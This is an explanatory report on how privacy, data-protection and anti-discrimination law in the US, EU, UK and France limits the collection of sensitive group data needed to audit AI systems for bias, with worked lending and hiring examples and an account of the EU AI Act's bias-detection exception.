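# Legal limits on collecting the data needed to audit and align AI systems

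## What a bias audit measures and how law can block it

A bias audit tests whether an AI system's decisions or errors differ between groups of people, such as men and women or people of different ethnic origin. The system might rank job applicants, price insurance or decide who gets a loan. The auditor sorts people by group, works out how often each group gets the job or the loan, and compares the rates. The calculation is simple, but it requires knowing which group each person belongs to. The organisation that runs the system often lacks this information, in many cases because of the law. Privacy and data protection laws restrict the collection of sensitive facts about people, and some anti-discrimination rules do the same, on the theory that a lender who does not know an applicant's race cannot discriminate on that basis.

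The groups of interest are mostly defined by protected characteristics, which are traits, such as race, sex, age or disability, on which equality law forbids discrimination. The list varies from place to place, as *Fair Enough?* (Regoli, Castelnovo and colleagues, 2023) sets out. Britain's Equality Act 2010 names nine characteristics. The EU's directives cover race and gender both at work and in the sale of goods and services, but religion, disability, age and sexual orientation only at work. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age.

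A missing attribute is information about group membership that an auditor needs but does not have. Regoli and colleagues, most of whom work at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, imagine a developer who builds a tool for ranking job applicants and takes care that gender and nationality do not unjustifiably affect the rankings. The developer's boss then points out that nobody can tell whether the same is true of religion or political opinion, because the application forms did not collect that information.

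Similar limits apply to the data used to train a model. Chatbot developers rely on training signals to align their models, that is, to make them behave as intended. A training signal is data, such as human ratings or user feedback, used during training to steer a model towards preferred behaviour. If most raters come from one group, the model may be fitted to that group's preferences, and the developer may lack the information about raters needed to check for this. The conversations that users give feedback on may also mention their illnesses or politics.

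### A lender with 1,000 applicants

Suppose a lender uses a model to decide on 1,000 loan applications, 800 from group A and 200 from group B.

| | Applicants | Approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 800 | 480 | 60% |
| Group B | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 560 | 56% |

Group B's approval rate divided by group A's is 0.67. An auditor with the group labels can easily compute this ratio. Without them, the lender has only the bottom row, an overall approval rate of 56%. That row would be the same if the lender had approved 56% of each group, or 448 people from group A and 112 from group B.

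A gap of this size is a reason to look further, but it does not prove that the lender has discriminated, because Group B may have lower incomes or heavier debts. American lawyers distinguish disparate treatment, which is treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic, from disparate impact, which is when a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. In employment cases, a disparate-impact claim has three steps. The claimant first shows that a particular practice causes the gap. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by identifying an equally effective practice with a smaller gap that the employer refuses to adopt. Charlotte Burrows is a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces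 federal law against discrimination at work. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) puts the question of justification more simply, asking whether a screening tool measures what the job requires. For the lender, the equivalent question is whether the model's score predicts repayment. Comparing approval rates helps only with the first step, but the other two rarely come up without it.

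An audit can also compare error rates across groups, such as how often the lender refused applicants who would have repaid. This is often the better test of a model, but it is harder to run because a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. This test also requires the group labels.

### The four-fifths rule

The usual rule of thumb for how large a gap should cause concern comes from American hiring law. The *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), adopted jointly by the EEOC and three other federal bodies, generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact", their term for a gap that needs justifying. The lender's ratio of 0.67 is below this 0.8 threshold. To reach it, the lender would have had to approve 96 people from group B, 16 more than it did.

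The agencies wrote the rule for hiring, promotion and similar decisions, and it is only borrowed for lending. Under the guidelines, it is also only a rough measure. A ratio below 0.8 may mean nothing if the numbers are small. If the lender had approved six of ten applicants from group A and two of five from group B, the ratio would again be 0.67, but one more approval in group B would close the gap. With 800 and 200 applicants, chance is a poor explanation because the gap of 20 percentage points is about five times its standard error. A ratio above 0.8 can still count as adverse impact if the difference is statistically and practically significant, or if the employer has discouraged applicants from one group. A special recruiting drive can also attract an unusual pool of candidates, so that a low ratio reflects who applied more than the effect of the test.

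The ratio can also hide large differences in refusal rates. A lender that approves 98% of group A and 90% of group B has a ratio of 0.92 and passes comfortably, although it refuses members of group B five times as often. The result also depends on how the auditor draws the groups. Regoli and colleagues point out that a system can treat men and women alike, and black and white people alike, while black women still fare much worse than white men. Checking every combination quickly leaves few people in each subgroup. Splitting the lender's 200 applicants in group B by sex, three age bands and disability leaves an average of fewer than 17 per subgroup.

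The rule's official standing in the United States is now in doubt. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI*, issued in May 2023, gave guidance on assessing adverse impact in AI hiring tools under Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. In an opinion of 9 June 2026, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel called the 1978 guidelines unconstitutional because, in its view, they press employers into race-based decisions to avoid liability. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, cited that opinion when it removed references to the guidelines from its own hiring regulations. That change took effect on 31 July, according to the law firm NT Lakis. The EEOC plans to withdraw the guidelines, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that it had sent the withdrawal to the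 White House for review.

The National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) explained that Title VII's disparate-impact provisions nonetheless remain in force, and that private claimants and state agencies can still use them. An employer that stops computing the ratio still faces the legal risk but loses a warning of it.

### Why deleting the group label does not remove the gap

Withholding the group label from a lender's model does not prevent it from discriminating, because the model can still use proxies. These are permitted pieces of data, such as a postcode or surname, that carry information about a protected characteristic. Researchers call withholding the label "fairness through unawareness", and Regoli and colleagues treat its failure as well established.

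In the extreme case, everyone in group A lives in the North postcode and everyone in group B lives in the South. A model that approves 60% of applicants from the North and 40% from the South reproduces the original table exactly without the group label, because postcode and label carry the same information.

Real neighbourhoods are mixed, so suppose this instead:

| | Group A | Group B | Approval rate in the postcode |
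|---|---|---|---|
| North | 700 | 50 | 64% |
| South | 100 | 150 | 32% |

Within each postcode, the model approves both groups at the same rate. It approves 480 people from group A (448 in the North and 32 in the South) and 80 from group B (32 in the North and 48 in the South). The overall approval rates are again 60% for group A and 40% for group B, even though the model did not use anyone's group.

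The gap disappears if the model and the two postcodes' approval rates stay the same but only where people live changes, so that each postcode has four applicants from group A for every one from group B. Both groups then have an approval rate of 56%. A lender without group labels cannot tell the two situations apart, because both have 750 applications from the North, 250 from the South and 560 approvals.

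Deleting the postcode as well may shrink the gap, but surnames, schools and shopping habits can carry some of the same information, and postcode may also be a legitimate indicator of the value of a house offered as security. Someone has to hold the labels to find out which inputs drive the gap and how much accuracy the lender would lose by dropping them. The Office of Legal Counsel, which is critical of such audits, concedes in a footnote that employers frequently cannot know whether a procedure has an adverse impact until they run a study.

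### Four kinds of legal barrier

The law can keep the labels from the lender in several ways, and they call for different remedies.

The most direct legal barrier to a bias audit is a ban on asking people which group they belong to. For most loans other than mortgages, Regulation B, the American rule on credit applications, generally bars lenders from asking applicants their race, so they don't have the group labels an audit needs.

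The law can also prohibit processing the data an audit needs. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, prohibits processing special-category data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. In *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations*, Ruohonen (2024) describes a dilemma in which EU law forbids discrimination on these grounds and expects developers to check high-risk AI systems for it, but generally prohibits them from collecting the data they need to do so. Age and gender are not special-category data, so the same lender faces a lower legal barrier when it compares men with women.

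General duties apply to all personal data, sensitive or not. One is data minimisation, the duty to process only the personal data necessary for a stated purpose. Whether this duty allows a lender to ask for applicants' ethnic origin depends largely on the purpose the lender states. Ethnic origin is unnecessary for deciding on a loan, so minimisation weighs against collecting it for that purpose alone. Testing loan decisions for ethnic bias does require it, but the duty still limits how much data the lender may collect. A sample of applicants may be enough, or age bands instead of dates of birth.

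Purpose limitation bars an organisation from reusing personal data for a purpose incompatible with the one it collected the data for. In Ruohonen's analysis, a company that gathers ethnic data to correct a biased hiring tool and later uses the data for advertising breaks both this rule and the EU's AI Act. Other cases are harder to judge. If the lender holds passport copies from its identity checks, whether it may use the places of birth on them for an audit depends on whether the audit is compatible with checking identity. The same difficulty arises when a developer wants to use old chatbot conversations as a training signal, because people wrote them to get help with something else.

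The harshest barrier is the criminal offence of possessing certain material, which mainly affects tests for harms other than bias. Where possessing child sexual abuse images is a crime in itself, a developer may commit the offence by testing whether an image model can produce them.

Legal departments add caution where the law is merely unclear. A bias audit creates a document that the other side in American litigation may be able to demand. The National Law Review article advises American employers to keep collecting and analysing workforce data, but through their lawyers, so that attorney-client privilege keeps the results confidential. Outsiders may therefore never learn what the audit found. A firm less sure of its legal position may decide not to run an audit at all.

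### Collecting, measuring and using

People who argue about "using race data" often mean different things by it. The lender collects the attribute when it asks 1,000 applicants for their group and stores the answers. It uses the attribute for measurement when it computes the 60% and 40% figures. It uses the attribute to change the model when it acts on that result. It could set a lower pass mark for group B alone, so that the label decides individual applications. Or it could retrain the model to give postcode less weight for everyone, so that the label guides the design but plays no part in any single decision.

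A legal system can permit one of these acts and forbid the next. In American hiring law, the EEOC's 1978 guidelines require employers to keep records that show the impact of their selection procedures by race, sex and ethnic group, and to guard those records against improper use. If an employer keeps no such records and has too few people from a group in the job, enforcement agencies may infer adverse impact from the lack of records. Acting on the data is riskier. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven had discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had outperformed the others. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, since the city lacked a strong basis in evidence for believing it would be liable for disparate impact if it kept the results.

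The Office of Legal Counsel goes further in its opinion, which treats even a neutral change as intentional discrimination if the purpose is to alter the racial balance. That would put the lender's retrained model in legal doubt, along with the separate pass mark, though courts may not go that far. The opinion does not restrict measurement, however, and it accepts statistics as one kind of evidence from which to infer intentional discrimination. In the EU, obtaining special-category data tends to be harder than correcting bias, and the AI Act's exception, where it applies, covers using the data for both detection and correction.

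People disagree about whether collecting demographic data can be kept separate from using it. Since 1966, American employers with at least 100 workers have had to send the EEOC an annual breakdown of their workforce by race and sex. In July 2026 the commission voted 2–1 to propose ending the requirement. Its chair, Andrea Lucas, argued that the reports may encourage employers to discriminate in order to diversify, which would mean that collecting the data leads to using it (Olson and Savage, 2026, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*). Kalpana Kotagal, who cast the dissenting vote, said the change would cripple the agency's ability to protect workers, and former commissioners called the reports a critical tool for finding patterns of discrimination. A less noticed proposal on the same agenda would drop the requirement to keep records that allow selection procedures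 to be analysed by race, sex and ethnicity. This proposal matters more for auditing AI, because testing a hiring tool requires data on who applied and who was turned down, and the annual reports count only employees.

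## Whether the GDPR forbids testing for ethnic and other sensitive bias

European data protection law restricts sensitive data partly to prevent discrimination. In 1973 the Council of Europe advised that organisations should generally not record information that might lead to unfair discrimination. Article 9 of the GDPR, which descends from that advice, bans the processing of special-category data, with ten exceptions. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) calls the ban's effect "preventive protection against discrimination", though proxies for sensitive data weaken this protection when a model makes the decisions.

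The argument that the GDPR blocks bias audits runs as follows:

1. To test whether a system is biased against people of a certain ethnic origin or religion, an organisation must process personal data showing who belongs to that group.
2. These are special-category data, which Article 9 prohibits processing unless an exception applies.
3. No exception covers a bias audit.
4. The audit is therefore unlawful.

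In a 2023 article, the Dutch legal scholars Marvin van Bekkum and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius reach the more cautious conclusion that the GDPR prohibits audits for ethnic and other sensitive bias in most circumstances, but not all. The article is also a chapter of van Bekkum's thesis, *Where Law meets Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### Whether an audit needs the attribute

The lender with 1,000 applicants could not detect its gap without group labels. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius make the same point with a hiring example. Half of the applicants have an immigrant background, but the model picks the fifty best application letters and none are from that half.

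Testing a model's inputs for a link with ethnicity still requires data on ethnicity. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025), in *Sensitive data, AI discrimination and the GDPR*, describe a system at the Dutch education agency that relied on age, education and distance, which can together conceal such a link. They propose testing for it by trying to predict ethnicity from those inputs, which requires a set of people whose ethnicity the tester already knows. Many technical methods for reducing bias also need such data, and *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025) points out that they tacitly assume the organisation has it.

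Still, some useful tests need no personal data about real applicants. An employer can invent pairs of CVs that are identical except that one mentions volunteering at a mosque and the other at a church, then compare the model's scores. Article 9 doesn't apply to these CVs because the applicants are fictional. The test shows whether visible signs of religion change the score, but not whether the model marks down the schools and neighbourhoods that many real Muslim applicants come from.

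The GDPR also stops applying once data are anonymous. An employer could therefore learn how many people of each religion its model turned down without being able to identify them. But the standard for anonymity is strict, and removing names is not enough. The French data protection authority, the CNIL, gives the example of a 31-year-old woman who has worked as a lawyer in a company's legal department for eight months. If nobody else fits that description, her answers to a survey are still personal data.

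So the first premise is true of an audit that attaches ethnic origin or religion to identifiable people, as most thorough audits do.

### Which traits are special-category data

The Article 9 list and the grounds in the EU's equality directives overlap without matching.

| Trait | Ground in the EU equality directives | Special category under Article 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnic origin | Yes | Yes |
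| Religion or belief | Yes | Yes |
| Sexual orientation | Yes | Yes |
| Disability | Yes | Yes, where it counts as health data |
| Age | Yes | No |
| Sex | Yes | No |
| Political opinions | No | Yes |
| Trade-union membership | No | Yes |
| Genetic data, and biometric data used for identification | No | Yes |

A lender auditing by age or sex therefore only has to meet the GDPR's ordinary duties. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius caution that age or sex might sometimes fall under the ban if courts read "health", "genetic" or "biometric" data broadly. A lender that wants to know how women of a particular ethnic origin fare also needs data on ethnicity, which the ban covers.

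Article 9 of the GDPR restricts the use of data on trade-union membership, so an employer who suspects that its shift-scheduling model gives union members the worst hours needs an exception to check. The EU anti-discrimination directives don't protect union members, so a legislature that writes an exception with the usual equality grounds in mind can easily leave them out, even where national law does protect them.

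### Data that reveal a trait indirectly

Lenders and employers have plenty of information from which they could guess a person's ethnic origin or religion, but the ban probably covers such guesses too, given the ruling of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) in *Case C-184/20 Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022). A Lithuanian anti-corruption law required heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission to publish much of each declaration online, including the name of the person's spouse or partner. A name is not sensitive in itself, but readers could often deduce from it whether the official was gay or straight.

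The wording of Article 9 left some doubt about whether it covers data that disclose a sensitive trait only indirectly. It refers to data "revealing" ethnic origin, political opinions, religion or union membership, but to data "concerning" health, sex life or sexual orientation, which could imply a more direct link. The CJEU refused to distinguish between the two, reasoning that the GDPR aims at a high level of protection, which would be weakened if the ban did not cover indirect disclosure. It therefore held that publishing data liable to disclose someone's sexual orientation indirectly is processing of special-category data. The conclusion is easier to reach for ethnic origin and religion, because Article 9 already uses the broader word "revealing" for them.

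The deduction also does not have to be certain. In *Case C‑21/23* (2024), a competitor sued a pharmacist who sold medicines through an online platform. As the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran explains in *Prescription Medicines and the GDPR*, the CJEU treated customers' order details as health data because there was a certain degree of probability that the medicines were for the customers themselves. The court had already held in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023) that the ban applies whether or not the information revealed is correct.

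Suppose a lender uses surnames to estimate that an applicant is 80% likely to be of Turkish origin. Under these rulings, the estimate is very probably special-category data, even if it is wrong. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius conclude that an organisation is not allowed to infer its applicants' ethnicity to avoid asking for it. Estimating also makes the consent exception harder to use. People can't consent to an estimate they don't know about, and a lender that asks permission to estimate someone's ethnicity could ask for the ethnicity directly.

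It is unclear how far the 2022 ruling extends. Taken literally, it could turn any list of customers' surnames and birthplaces, which almost every business has, into special-category data. A narrower reading would apply the ban only when an organisation draws the inference. This would spare ordinary customer lists but wouldn't help an auditor, who draws the inference on purpose. A lender has a better argument that the ban doesn't apply if it compares approval rates between postcodes with different census profiles and never gives individuals an ethnic score. However, it then learns about neighbourhoods and only indirectly about ethnic groups.

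### The exceptions an auditor might use

Article 9(2) contains a closed list of ten exceptions. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius follow legal commentary in interpreting all ten narrowly. Five of the exceptions might help an auditor.

**Explicit consent** requires a person to agree by a clear positive act, for a specific purpose that they understand. Consent must also be free, and the GDPR's preamble says it is not a valid basis where there is a clear imbalance between the two sides. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body in which Europe's data protection authorities cooperate, thinks that current or future employees are unlikely to feel able to refuse an employer. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius argue that job applicants' consent to state their ethnicity is therefore generally invalid, because they may fear that they won't get the job if they refuse.

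They suggest that an employer could ask rejected applicants for consent after filling the post, when refusing can no longer hurt their chances. They expect employers to find this awkward, and too many refusals would make the sample unrepresentative. Consent is more realistic where the organisation has no such power, as when a music service asks its listeners. But Article 9 lets the EU or a member state pass a law that prevents consent from lifting the ban on processing sensitive data.

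The CNIL is more willing to accept consent at work. Its guidance on staff diversity surveys, *Recommandation relative au traitement des données à caractère personnel* (2025), treats explicit consent as the only exception that can cover the sensitive questions, and accepts that employees can give it if the employer removes the pressure to agree. Employees must be free to skip any question. The employer may not reward those who take part or keep a list of those who don't, and an outside body should preferably collect the answers. This largely meets the EDPB's concern, because an employer that doesn't know who refused cannot punish them. The EDPB itself rules out consent for most, but not all, data processing at work.

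An organisation may process special-category data where this is necessary to carry out its obligations under employment and social protection law. Employers must not discriminate, and they are liable for indirect discrimination (the EU's counterpart to disparate impact) even if they didn't know their model was causing it. But an EU or national law, or a collective agreement under national law, must also authorise the processing and provide safeguards. A law that forbids religious discrimination, for example, does not by itself authorise employers to record religion.

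Dutch law, for example, authorises employers to process health data where necessary to help sick employees return to work, though the Dutch regulator expects them to keep reconsidering whether they need the data. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius knew of no similar law for auditing AI. The closest they found was a Finnish duty on employers, public authorities and education providers to assess equality in their work, and they did not know whether its drafters had AI audits in mind. A collective agreement can also provide the authorisation, so unions and employers in some countries might be able to create this exception themselves. A lender testing its loan decisions cannot use this exception.

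**Substantial public interest.** Fighting discrimination probably qualifies as a substantial public interest, but here too the processing needs a basis in EU or national law, which must be proportionate and include specific safeguards. In 2013, while the GDPR was still a draft, the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency suggested that the regulation should explicitly allow collecting sensitive data to combat discrimination. The legislature did not adopt the suggestion, but it later wrote a narrower exception for detecting and correcting bias into the AI Act, now in Article 4a.

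The GDPR's exception for research and statistics also requires a law, but some countries have general ones. Germany's Federal Data Protection Act allows an organisation to process special-category data for research or statistics without consent if its interests substantially outweigh those of the people concerned. An approval rate by ethnic group is a statistic in the ordinary sense. The GDPR's preamble describes statistical purposes as producing aggregate results that are not used to support decisions about any particular person, which fits measuring bias better than using the data to retrain a model. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius conclude that no current national law provides an exception for fighting discrimination. General provisions like the German one leave room to argue otherwise, but a company that relied on one to test its own product would take a legal risk.

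The GDPR's exception for legal claims lets a lender process sensitive data it needs to defend itself when a rejected applicant sues. According to the commentary that van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius cite, the exception covers only claims that someone has brought or is about to bring, so a lender can't use it to audit all applicants in case one sues later.

Some scholars of equality law think these obstacles are exaggerated. One wants to "myth bust" the idea that data protection law hinders the collection of equality data. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius reply that they found no detailed legal argument that the obstacles are exaggerated. The two sides may disagree partly because they have different projects in mind. A voluntary survey or an official statistical study can often rely on consent, anonymity or a statistics law, but a company that wants to record the ethnic origin of each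 of last year's applicants usually can't rely on any of these.

An organisation that qualifies for an exception to Article 9 must also have one of the legal grounds that the GDPR requires for processing any personal data. For a private company, the most plausible ground is its legitimate interest in the audit. The CNIL recommends the same ground for diversity surveys.

The fourth step, that the audit is unlawful, therefore follows when a company labels identifiable people by ethnic origin or religion without their consent and no specific law allows it, which is a common kind of audit. It doesn't follow for audits that test for age or sex bias, or for those that use invented applicants, anonymous surveys or data from people who freely agree.

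The risk a company runs by going ahead anyway is hard to estimate. Ruohonen notes that breaches of the Article 9 ban do not rank high among the legal reasons for GDPR fines, and suggests that the ban's exceptions may partly explain this. But fines would also be rare if most companies avoided sensitive data, so the low ranking does not show that regulators would tolerate an audit.

### How the UK and France differ

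The UK created an exception while it was still an EU member, using the GDPR's clause on substantial public interest. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius knew of no other member state that had done so, although the Dutch government was considering it when they wrote. Paragraph 8 of Schedule 1 to the UK's Data Protection Act 2018 lets an organisation process data on ethnic origin, religious or philosophical beliefs, health and sexual orientation where this is necessary to review whether different groups receive equal opportunity or treatment. The paragraph doesn't cover union membership or political opinions.

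The conditions of paragraph 8 suit a bias audit well. The organisation may not use the data for measures or decisions about a particular person, and it must stop processing someone's data within a reasonable time if that person objects in writing. It can't rely on the paragraph if the processing is likely to cause anyone substantial damage or distress, and it needs a written policy on how it handles the data. So a British lender can ask applicants for their ethnic origin and compare approval rates without relying on their consent. It can't use paragraph 8 to give one group a lower pass mark, because it would then be using ethnic origin to decide individual applications. It is less clear whether the lender can use the data to retrain the model for everyone.

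France is stricter about data on race and ethnic origin. Article 1 of its constitution guarantees equality before the law without distinction of origin, race or religion. In decision 2007-557 DC of 15 November 2007, the Constitutional Council held that studies measuring diversity may use objective data but may not be based on ethnic origin or race. Because this limit is constitutional, employees' consent does not remove it, and it applies even to anonymous surveys that fall outside the GDPR.

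Under the CNIL's reading of the decision, employers may not ask employees their race or have them choose an ethnic group from a list such as Asian, Arab or Scandinavian. They may ask where employees and their parents were born and what nationality they had at birth. They may also ask how employees think other people see them, with "from the African continent" as a possible answer, although the CNIL prefers open questions here because a list of options can start to look like an ethnic classification. Employers may also ask whether employees feel they belong to a group that suffers unequal treatment because of origin or skin colour.

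The permitted questions give an auditor a rough substitute for ethnic origin. The factual ones work for immigrants and their children but miss later generations. If a woman and her parents were born in Lyon but her grandparents came from Algeria, she gives the same answers about birthplace as a colleague whose family has always lived in Lyon. An auditor can tell the two apart only by using the questions about perception, and those answers depend on how each woman thinks others see her.

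The CNIL's 2025 guidance also has a narrower purpose than auditing AI. It covers questionnaires that employers give to their own staff, and the CNIL says that any other use of its advice requires a separate analysis. Employers may use the answers only for collective measures, never for decisions about an individual, even favourable ones. A 2012 guide by the CNIL and the Défenseur des droits, France's rights ombudsman, also covered analysing personnel files.

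### Testing a hiring model for religious bias

Religion is a hard case because EU law forbids employers to discriminate on that ground, but data about it is special-category data and few employers have any. Suppose an employer receives 2,000 applications for one job. Its model selects 400 applicants for interviews and rejects the other 1,600, and the employer wants to know whether Muslim applicants had a fair chance.

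The easiest first step is to test the model on invented CVs that differ only in whether the applicant volunteers at a mosque or a church, which requires no data on real people's religion. If the model scores the mosque volunteer lower, the employer has found a serious fault and can start correcting it. Even if the scores are equal, real Muslim applicants may still do worse because of proxies for religion.

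Guessing religion from the names of the real applicants is legally the worst option. The guesses are very probably special-category data under the CJEU's rulings, and the applicants haven't consented to them. Some CVs reveal religion, for example by mentioning a parish youth group, but sorting applicants by such details also means processing special-category data. The results would also be unreliable, because applicants who mention their religion may differ from those who don't.

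The application form is a poor place to ask for sensitive data, because the EDPB objects to relying on consent from future employees. France's Labour Code also lets employers request information from applicants only to assess their ability to do the job. Consent is more credible after the post is filled. With one vacancy, 1,999 of the 2,000 applicants are rejected, including 399 of the 400 the model put forward, so a survey of rejected applicants can still compare the people it put forward with those it did not.

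The employer could also try to keep the survey anonymous. It might send one link to everyone the model put forward and another to everyone it rejected, and ask only about religion. Suppose a quarter of each group replies:

| | Replies | Muslim | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put forward by the model | 100 | 4 | 96 |
| Rejected by the model | 400 | 36 | 364 |
| Share put forward | 20% | 10% | 21% |

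Muslim applicants in this sample were put forward about half as often as everyone else, well below the American four-fifths threshold. But only four of the 40 Muslims were put forward, and if religion made no difference, there would still be about a 7% chance of four or fewer. The employer would do better to combine several recruitment rounds before drawing a conclusion. It would also have to assume that Muslims who were put forward and Muslims who were rejected were equally willing to reply.

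Small numbers threaten anonymity too. If only one person on the list of 400 has a recognisably Muslim name, a single "Muslim" reply from that group may identify them. An outside body could collect the replies and withhold any result below a minimum size, a precaution the CNIL suggests for staff surveys. If the replies are not anonymous, the employer needs explicit consent and should delete them once it has its statistics. The CNIL considers six months after a survey closes long enough to keep them.

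What employers may ask depends on the country. The CNIL reads the 2007 decision as limiting only how employers word questions about ethnic origin and race. A French employer can therefore ask people directly about their religion in a diversity survey, with their explicit consent, but not about their ethnic group. An employer in Great Britain could ask all applicants on a separate monitoring form and rely on paragraph 8. In Northern Ireland, the Fair Employment and Treatment Order 1998 requires employers with more than ten staff to monitor whether employees and applicants come from the Protestant or the Roman Catholic community. That duty doesn't cover Muslims as a separate group, but it shows that a legislature can make monitoring by religion routine.

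An anonymous survey can show the employer that a gap exists, but not why. To find out whether the model penalises certain schools, languages or career breaks, the employer has to link each applicant's religion to the rest of their application, which makes the data personal again. An employer in the EU then needs explicit consent, probably obtained through an outside body, or has to qualify for the exception in the AI Act.

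## The EU AI Act's exception for detecting and correcting bias

The EU legislature relied on the GDPR's exception for laws that serve a substantial public interest when it passed the AI Act in 2024. Article 10(5) of the Act allowed providers of high-risk AI systems to process special-category data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name, while a deployer uses the system in its work. High-risk systems include many that rank job applicants, assess creditworthiness or decide who gets a university place.

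Article 10(5) was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but it never took effect because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) of the European Parliament and the Council of the EU replaced it with Article 4a six days earlier. The first paragraph of the new article keeps most of the old wording, so van Bekkum's detailed reading of Article 10(5) in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (2025) is still useful. The second paragraph is new and extends the permission to deployers and to AI systems and models that are not high-risk.

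### Legal basis and starting date

Article 4a relies on the GDPR's exception for substantial public interest, Article 9(2)(g), which requires a proportionate law with specific safeguards. The EU legislature states in recital 9 of the preamble to the 2026 regulation that detecting and correcting bias is such an interest because it protects people from harm, including discrimination, and that Article 4a's conditions satisfy the GDPR. The CJEU could disagree, since recitals do not bind it. Unless the CJEU does so, organisations can rely on Article 4a without waiting for a national law, because the AI Act is an EU law of the kind that Article 9(2)(g) requires.

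It is unclear whether Article 4a overrides the French Constitutional Council's ban on diversity studies based on ethnic origin, because the article permits organisations to process data on ethnic origin but does not require them to. The ban comes from the French constitution.

The exception lifts only the GDPR's Article 9 ban, so an organisation still needs one of the GDPR's ordinary legal grounds. Van Bekkum considered a legal obligation the most plausible ground, because Article 10(2) of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data sets for bias. But that duty starts only on 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A company that tests for bias earlier will probably have to rely on its legitimate interests, which means telling people about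 the audit and letting them object. If many object, the remaining data may no longer be representative.

Article 4a already applies. The legislature put it in the AI Act's opening chapter, whereas Article 10(5) was among the high-risk requirements and would have been delayed with them. The aim, according to Recital 9, is to let providers look for bias lawfully while they prepare for the new duties. Both possible start dates have passed. The recital links the start to the AI Act's general date of application, 2 August 2026, while the article's place in the opening chapter points to 27 July, when the amending regulation entered into force.

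### The six conditions

If the lender with 1,000 applicants built its own credit model and wants to compare approval rates by ethnic origin, it has to meet all six conditions in Article 4a(1).

Condition (a) rules out the exception if the lender could detect and correct bias effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. The lender should therefore consider less intrusive tests first, such as running invented applications through the model, and work out what they would miss. Synthetic data are artificial records that imitate the statistical patterns in real ones. Van Bekkum points out that a provider needs a representative sample of real sensitive data to generate them, which limits their use as an alternative. The lender might need the exception once to create a synthetic data set, and then have to use that set for later tests.

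Condition (b) requires technical limits on reusing the data and state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation. The lender could store ethnic origin in a separate database under random codes, keep the key elsewhere and block exports to the systems its marketing and lending staff use. The GDPR would still apply, because anyone with the key could identify the applicants.

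Under condition (c), only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality may see the data, and the lender must control and document access. In practice it would need a short list of named analysts and a log of each time one of them opens the database.

Condition (d) forbids the organisation to pass the data to other parties or give them access. If the lender had bought its model, it could not send the vendor a list of applicants with their ethnic origins for retraining the model. It could send a table of approval rates by group, provided nobody could identify an applicant from it. Van Bekkum thought a provider could still receive data, at least in anonymised form, from a body that had collected them lawfully, such as a national statistics office. The condition also raises doubts about whether the organisation may use outside auditors.

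Condition (e) requires the lender to delete the data once it corrects the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. The lender therefore has to set a retention period at the start and keep track of every copy, including those in test sets and backups.

The GDPR already requires organisations to keep records of how they process personal data. The final condition, (f), requires these records to also explain why the sensitive data were strictly necessary and why other data would not have been enough. If the lender tried invented applications first, it would explain here what it could not detect with them. Data protection authorities can ask to see the records, but the lender does not have to publish them.

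The phrase "strictly necessary" also limits how much data the lender may process. The CJEU applies this standard in data protection cases, and in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014) it held that an EU law on retaining communications data did not set precise enough limits. Van Bekkum infers that a provider must decide which biases to look for and choose the least intrusive method that works, for example by testing a sample of people instead of everyone.

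The size of that sample depends on the gap the lender wants to detect. If the model's underlying approval rates are 60% for group A and 40% for group B, a random sample of about 300 applicants, some 60 of them from group B, has roughly an 80% chance of showing a statistically significant difference. To detect a gap of ten percentage points equally reliably, the lender would need about 1,200 applicants, which is more than it has. A lender looking for small gaps can therefore justify collecting everyone's ethnic origin more easily than one that only wants to rule out a large gap.

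### Deployers and other AI systems

Article 4a(2) extends the permission, under the same six conditions, to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. The processing must be strictly necessary to detect and correct biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits.

A lender that licenses its model from a vendor can now use the exception to test its own decisions for bias. Under Article 10(5), only the vendor could have used it. Van Bekkum saw this as a serious weakness because bias depends on where and how an organisation uses a system. For example, a Greek company that develops hiring software may know little about the people who apply to a Dutch employer.

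Another of van Bekkum's examples is the Dutch dating app Breeze. In 2023 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Breeze was both allowed and required to adjust its algorithm to prevent discrimination. But dating apps are not high-risk systems, so Article 10(5) would not have let Breeze process data on its users' ethnic origin for this purpose, though paragraph 2 now probably does.

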